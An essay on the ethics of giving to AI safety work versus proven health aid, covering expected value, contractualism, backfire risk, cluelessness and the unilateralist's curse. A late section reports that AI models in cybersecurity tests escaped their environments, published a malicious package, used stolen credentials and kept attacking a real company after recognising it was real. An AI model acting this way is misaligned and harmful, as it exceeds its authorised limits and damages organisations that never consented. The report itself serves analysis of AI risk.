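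Published estimates for reducing catastrophic risk start with a judgement about what a very large sum would achieve, then divide by the cost to estimate the effect of a small gift. The table uses two estimates given earlier, one by Greaves and MacAskill and one by Shulman and Thornley. It counts only the 8 billion people now alive and assumes that the catastrophe would kill them all.

| Use of 5,000 dollars | Expected lives saved | Main basis |
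|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's top charities | 0.9 to 1.4 | trials, and data on deaths and costs |
| AI safety work, on Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound | 0.4 | 1 billion dollars has one chance in 100,000 of averting a catastrophe |
| Shulman and Thornley's programme | 0.1 to 0.5 | 400 billion dollars cuts the risk by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points |
| AI safety work, in the donor's example | 8 | an assumption |

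Proven aid saves more people alive today on both published estimates. But both estimates are deliberately cautious, and most of the spending Shulman and Thornley propose would go to dangers other than AI. If the 10 billion dollars they allow for AI cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points without the rest of the spending, 5,000 dollars would save 4 lives. A donor can therefore make either option look better by guessing how much the money reduces the risk, and nobody can show that the guess is wrong.

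Supporters of AI safety work often reply that future generations would tip the balance. David Thorstad argues that this reply gets weaker if the world is very dangerous, because people who escape one catastrophe may soon face another. Suppose humanity has the same probability r of going extinct in every century. If it survives this century, the number of further centuries it can expect to survive is

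(1 − r) / r

The expected future is 99 more centuries if the risk is 1% per century, but only four if it is 20%. If 10 billion people are born in each of those centuries, lowering this century's risk by one in a billion adds 990 future lives in expectation at 1% risk, but only 40 at 20%. With Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 100 trillion future people, the same reduction would add about 100,000 lives.

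To keep the larger number, someone has to believe that the danger is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. That might happen if people learn to control advanced AI and then use it to protect themselves from other dangers, but this claim needs its own argument. Thorstad's point means that the donor can't assume the future is so valuable that the other uncertainties no longer matter. It doesn't affect the eight living people the gift is supposed to save, and it doesn't make proven aid the better choice for someone who counts future people in full, since 40 lives are still far more than one.

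### Claims and places

In *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, Rethink Priorities argues that a donor who gives at all should generally prefer malaria prevention, even when work to prevent extinction has the higher expected value. Contractualism, as T. M. Scanlon developed it in 1998, holds that an act is wrong if we could not justify it to each person it affects, and that people cannot combine their claims into a larger one. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and you can remove either her risk or all of theirs. Rethink Priorities thinks you should probably help Amy, because you can do much more for her than for any one of the others. A child who may die of malaria likewise has a far stronger claim than anyone whose chance of surviving an extinction event would rise by a tiny amount. The obvious objection is that many small chances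 can add up. Helping the 200 saves two lives on average, while helping Amy saves half a life. If there were 2,000 of them with independent risks, helping them would almost certainly save several lives, and probably about 20.

The case for giving to the malaria charity also depends on that objection. Malaria medicine has about a 1 in 570 chance of saving the life of a child who receives it, so the child's claim to help is much weaker than that of a patient who will certainly die without an operation. Suppose the operation costs $100,000, enough to prevent about 25 deaths from malaria. If only the strongest claim counted, the donor would have to pay for the operation and let about 25 children die.

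Rethink Priorities allows weaker claims to add up if they are not too much weaker. Another view adds up small chances only when together they make it almost certain that somebody will live. This view can also let a large gift of malaria medicine outweigh the operation, because the children's risks are largely independent, while still excluding the gift to AI safety work. It matches what many people seem to mean when they say that proven aid actually saves lives.

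Attachment to a place is a narrower reason. A donor who has lived in the same town for forty years may want to support its food bank, and AI safety work is a very inefficient way to help one town. If 100,000 people live there, a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk saves an expected 0.0001 lives in the town. But this attachment is no reason to prefer malaria medicine in Nigeria to AI safety work, unless the donor also has ties to Nigeria. The donor also has no duty to put local aid first. Rethink Priorities concludes that contractualism does not require us to put people with whom we have special relations ahead of badly-off strangers far away.

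### Permission, duty and better estimates

It is permissible for donors to choose proven aid because they doubt the estimate of how much their money would reduce AI risk, or because they dislike unknown probabilities. Neither reason would apply if a completely reliable study found that 5,000 dollars lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by exactly one in a billion. If the study instead found a much smaller effect, donors who count only living people and accept the conditional duty of effectiveness could have a duty to choose proven aid.

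The study would make no difference to someone who just wants to be sure of saving a life. Like other personal concerns, this wish can at most weakly permit choosing sure help, because it is about the donor's part in the rescue rather than how safe people are. Someone who wants the world to avoid its worst outcomes should see the study as a reason to give to AI safety work.

Attachment to a place would also remain a reason to give there even if donors had better estimates of how much good each gift would do. But it can only make that gift permissible, not required, and it becomes a weaker excuse as the difference in expected good between the two gifts grows.

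Only the argument from individual claims could make proven aid a duty for anyone who gives. If a one-in-a-billion chance of being saved never counts against a child's much larger chance, a donor who chose AI safety work would wrong the child, and more precise estimates of the total number of lives at stake would not change that. If such small chances do count when there are enough of them, there is no such duty, and a donor who was sure of the one-in-a-billion figure would need one of the other reasons to choose the health charity. A donor who cannot decide between these views has a reasonable case for treating either gift as permissible.

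## When efforts to reduce risk may increase it

Suppose a boulder has pinned a caver, who has a 50% chance of surviving if you wait with her for the rescue team. If you try to pull her out now, you have a 60% chance of raising her chance of survival to 80%, and a 40% chance of dislodging the boulder onto her and lowering her chance of survival to 20%. On average, pulling raises her chance to 56%, so you should probably pull. But suppose the boulder might instead roll down a shaft and kill someone who was in no danger. Many people would then want much better odds before they pulled.

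Non-consequentialists have an explanation for this caution. Philippa Foot imagined a driver who is racing to save five people from the tide and can reach them only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must stop. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) traces this judgement to two asymmetries. The first is that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it. Kagan pointed out that this doesn't fully explain the judgement, because driving on also means actively saving five people. The explanation also needs the second asymmetry, which is that reasons against harming someone are stronger than reasons to benefit someone else by the same amount.

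An effort backfires if it raises the risk it was meant to lower. Suppose an effort lowers a risk by a with probability q and otherwise raises it by b, and that harm counts w times as much as benefit. The effort is justified only if

qa > w(1 − q)b

If q is 0.6, a equals b and w is 2, the left side is 0.6a and the right side is 0.8a. The effort therefore fails the test, although it lowers the risk on average. The table shows how high q must be for an effort to pass.

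| Weight on harm | Backfire a tenth as large as the benefit | Equally large | Twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | above 9% | above 50% | above 67% |
| w = 2 | above 17% | above 67% | above 80% |
| w = 5 | above 33% | above 83% | above 91% |

Nobody has an agreed value for w. Foot's case suggests at least 5, if one number is supposed to cover every case.

The donor's gift to AI safety work could be a gamble of this kind. Suppose giving $5,000 has a 60% chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by five in a billion and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, the gift lowers the probability by one in a billion, which saves eight lives in expectation. That figure is 24 expected lives saved minus 16 expected lives lost. But if harms count twice as much as benefits, the 16 lives lost count as 32, the gift's value falls to minus 8 lives, and the donor should not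 make it.

### The paralysis argument

Giving harm extra weight in every case has absurd results. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a box containing two enchanted dice. If you shake it, you gain a dollar, and a low roll saves a life while a high roll kills someone. They think a non-consequentialist must not shake the box, because the chance of saving a life does not make up for the chance of killing.

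Driving to the supermarket is similar. Your car slightly delays other drivers, and so changes which children some of them conceive. Some of the people who exist because of your trip will cause fatal accidents, as would some of the people they replaced. Over the centuries, your trip may cause and prevent thousands of deaths. If the deaths you cause count for more than those you prevent, you should not go.

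Staying at home also affects who is born, but MacAskill and Mogensen argue that you would then allow the resulting deaths rather than cause them. The chance of saving lives by going out gives you little reason to go, because it matters little whether you save people yourself or let others do it. For example, if you can use the last vial of a medicine to save one person, or leave it for someone who will save five, you should leave it. It seems to follow that you should do as little as possible for the rest of your life. They offer this conclusion as a reason to doubt the asymmetries rather than as advice.

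MacAskill and Mogensen reject the reply that we are not responsible for effects we cannot foresee. They argue that "foreseeable" would have to mean something like "probable enough", and that no single probability threshold works. Even if you may ignore a tiny risk that pressing a button will kill one person, you should think again if you learn that it might kill a million. They also deny that other people's choices or complicated causes remove your responsibility. An arms dealer should not sell to a murderous dictator, even if a competitor will make the sale instead. And if you press a button on a machine with millions of hidden parts and a spectator dies as a result, you have killed the spectator.

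One further reply draws on Parfit's non-identity problem, which suggests that your trip cannot harm people who would not otherwise have existed. But for hundreds of years after the trip, many of its victims would have existed anyway. Another reply is that staying still can itself be a way of doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until they suffocate, you have not merely let them die. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual.

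The most promising reply is that driving to the supermarket makes nobody's prospects worse, since it is as likely to save any given person as to kill them. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh 2023) develops this into the general view that harm gets extra weight only if the act raises someone's risk, judged in advance. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this kind of reply with Frances Kamm's example of a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever stopping would cost more lives on board. They think a town may not use the ambulance, even though it might make everyone there safer. One could answer that the ambulance does raise a particular pedestrian's risk once it is heading for them, whereas nobody ever learns whom a trip to the supermarket will kill.

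If Unruh is right, the donor need not count harm double and can set w to 1, in which case the gift passes. The gift is a gamble, but it lowers everyone's risk on average, just as pulling the trapped caver raises her own chance of survival. Harm would still get extra weight if a safety project endangered a few people for the benefit of everyone else.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution, which is to devote our lives to improving the far future. Preventing extinction might do so much good that it justifies the unforeseeable harms we cause along the way. Southan explains that the benefits must be overwhelmingly larger than the harms. But this helps only people who can tell which efforts will improve the future, and a donor who fears that AI safety work will backfire is unsure which ones will.

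### Not knowing which way an effort will push

Philosophers call this kind of ignorance cluelessness. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes a simple form from a complex one. Helping an old woman across the road is an example of the simple form. If you help her, you will also change who is born, and the good and bad effects of that are very unlikely to cancel out exactly. But you have no more reason to expect a disaster if you help her than if you walk past. The unknown effects therefore add nothing to the expected value of helping, and you can decide based on the effect you do foresee, her getting across safely.

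We cannot assume that an action's possible good and bad effects cancel out when there are specific reasons to expect each and no good way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and regards it as a pressing problem for effective altruists. For example, research that makes AI systems more reliable could prevent an accident, but it could also speed up AI development. We cannot treat these two possibilities as equally likely just because we do not know which is likelier. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails, and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes. If so, even helping an old woman across the road is harder to justify by its consequences.

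Suppose the donor can conclude from the evidence only that q is between 30% and 80%. With equal gains and losses of five in a billion, the gift to AI safety work is worth between minus 16 and 24 expected lives, while the health charity saves about one. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, discusses the maximality rule, which excludes an option only if some alternative is better on every reasonable estimate. Neither gift is better on every estimate here, so the rule permits either. The rule gives donors a lot of freedom, and Mogensen argues that it is in tension with many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed.

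*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reach a more definite answer. In one version, summarised in *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), you set aside everyone for whom it is indeterminate which option is better, and add up the effects on the rest. If the donor cannot tell whether AI safety work would help or harm the 8 billion, but knows that medicine would help the patient, bracketing favours the health charity. Kollin and colleagues likewise conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term. They acknowledge that it can produce circular rankings. It is also very sensitive to small changes in evidence. If the donor learned just enough to raise the lowest reasonable value of q from 49% to 51%, all 8 billion people would count again.

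### When one person can act for everyone

Even people with good evidence and good motives can do harm if any one of them can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes twenty imaginary countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. Whether the particles are released depends on the most optimistic estimate of the net benefit, which is probably too high.

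If each of N people has an independent probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

In their model, each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person acting alone goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty.

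Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, hold a vote, or ask themselves whether most of those able to act would approve. The curse also works in reverse when everyone's cooperation is necessary, because the most pessimistic person can then block a good project. An agreement between AI companies to slow down could fail in this way if one company refused to join.

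One objection is that dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this argument, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. They reply that successful dissent may be more memorable than failed dissent, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons.

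In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested how people behave in such situations. In eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, people usually went ahead too often. But fear of sole responsibility made them more cautious, especially when the stakes were high and few others could act.

The unilateralist's curse matters less to someone who adds 5,000 dollars to a large existing programme than to someone who publishes a dangerous discovery or starts an AI company. But if a project is short of money because twenty well-informed funders turned it down, a donor should find out why before giving.

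### Safety-minded founders and the race that followed

OpenAI began in 2015 partly out of concern about who would control advanced AI. In an email to Elon Musk that May, Sam Altman doubted that anyone could stop its development and suggested that it would be better for someone other than Google to build it first. In 2021 several former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic with a stronger emphasis on safety. Both companies now compete with Google to build the most capable systems.

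Some of the evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic sped up AI development is fairly strong. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google took about ten weeks to announce a rival, Bard. But this mainly shows that OpenAI changed when products appeared, not how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive. Google researchers had already published the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, in 2017, and other companies might have set off the same competition a year or two later. We can't observe what would have happened without OpenAI or Anthropic, so any estimate of how much they sped up development is largely guesswork.

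Anthropic's defence is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for companies that care about safety to be at the frontier, where they can study the most capable systems, show rivals what good practice looks like and influence regulation. This is an argument about replaceability, like the one about the next candidate for a job, and arms dealers use the same excuse. Unlike arms dealers, the companies can say that their products are useful and that they are trying to make them safe. But if w is greater than 1, a founder has to justify what their own company adds to the danger, as well as show that a less careful company would have done slightly more damage.

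### Research that makes AI both safer and more useful

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI systems from human preferences. People compared pairs of behaviours, a second model learned to predict which they would prefer, and the system learned to behave in ways that model rated highly. Several of the researchers hoped this would help make advanced AI do what people want.

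The method also made language models much better products. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT. This is good evidence that safety research made AI more useful, and the research probably attracted money to the field. It is much harder to show that the research raised the risk of a catastrophe, since the same systems would have been harder to control without it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, has argued that holding it back might only have hidden what the models could do and led to more sudden progress later.

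A donor can sometimes reduce this kind of backfire by choosing what to fund. A test that detects dangerous systems may improve them less than a new training method would, although a company can also use test results to make a better product.

### When the safety tests did the damage

Companies test how well their models can hack so that they know what safeguards to build before release. In 2026 some of these tests caused the kind of harm they were supposed to prevent. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

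In each incident, a Claude model was supposed to retrieve hidden information from a practice target. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos 5's misbehaviour the worst. The model published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

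Anthropic first argued that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, and realistic targets are normal in such exercises. In September Anthropic largely withdrew this defence. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning that explained away evidence of real harm.

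Anthropic still maintains that the models stuck to their assigned tasks and did not try to hide what they did. It also says that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and that the safeguards on its released models would have provided further protection. The point about isolation is convincing for these four cases, but deliberately giving a model internet access can be dangerous too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

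The causal evidence is far stronger here than for the race between companies. Transcripts record what the models did, and these break-ins would not have happened without the tests. But this does not show that testing raises the risk of an AI catastrophe, because the damage was limited and the investigation revealed a fault that Anthropic's earlier checks had missed. The company has since added tests for it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

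The organisations that the models attacked had not agreed to take part, and they bore a risk for everyone else's benefit. So even on Unruh's view, harm to them should get extra weight. This is a reason to test more carefully rather than stop testing. Checking beforehand whether the machines could reach the internet would have taken very little effort, and reasonable care requires such easy precautions.

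### What doubt leaves of the duty

If you are afraid that pulling the caver will dislodge the boulder, you may have no duty to pull, and pulling may even be wrong. But you cannot just walk away. You can shine a torch on the boulder to see what is holding it, call the rescue team, or wedge the boulder before anyone touches the caver. These actions require little of you and are unlikely to hurt anybody.

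The donor's gamble shows how valuable investigation can be. With a 60% chance that the project helps and a 40% chance that it does equal harm, giving the full 5,000 dollars saves eight lives in expectation, or has a weighted value of minus 8 if harm counts double. Suppose the donor could instead spend half the money to learn for certain whether the project helps, and give the other half only if it does. That plan has a 60% chance of saving 20 expected lives, an average of 12, with no risk of doing harm.

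Real investigations are less reliable. If this one gave the right answer 80% of the time, a favourable result would raise the probability that the project helps from 60% to about 86%, well above the 67% needed when harm counts double. Even with that extra weight on harm, the donor's plan would be worth about 6 lives, which is still much better than giving without checking. If an investigation would cost almost as much as the gift and the donor would learn very little from it, they have no duty to pay for it.

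Much of this work is too expensive for one donor to do well, so donors have a reason to share it. Several donors could pay for one review, publish what they learn and agree not to fund any project that most of them think is harmful. They could also look for projects that would do little damage if they failed. The table shows that if a backfire would be only a tenth as large as the benefit, even someone who counts harm five times as heavily as benefit needs just over a one in three chance of success.

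Sometimes the donor will investigate and still have no idea whether any available AI safety project helps. In that case it is hard to see how they could have a duty to fund one, and they may give to the health charity instead. An AI company with the same uncertainty has less freedom. The donor can avoid adding to the danger by keeping their money, but a company that keeps building more powerful systems while it waits for better evidence is still imposing risk on everyone else.
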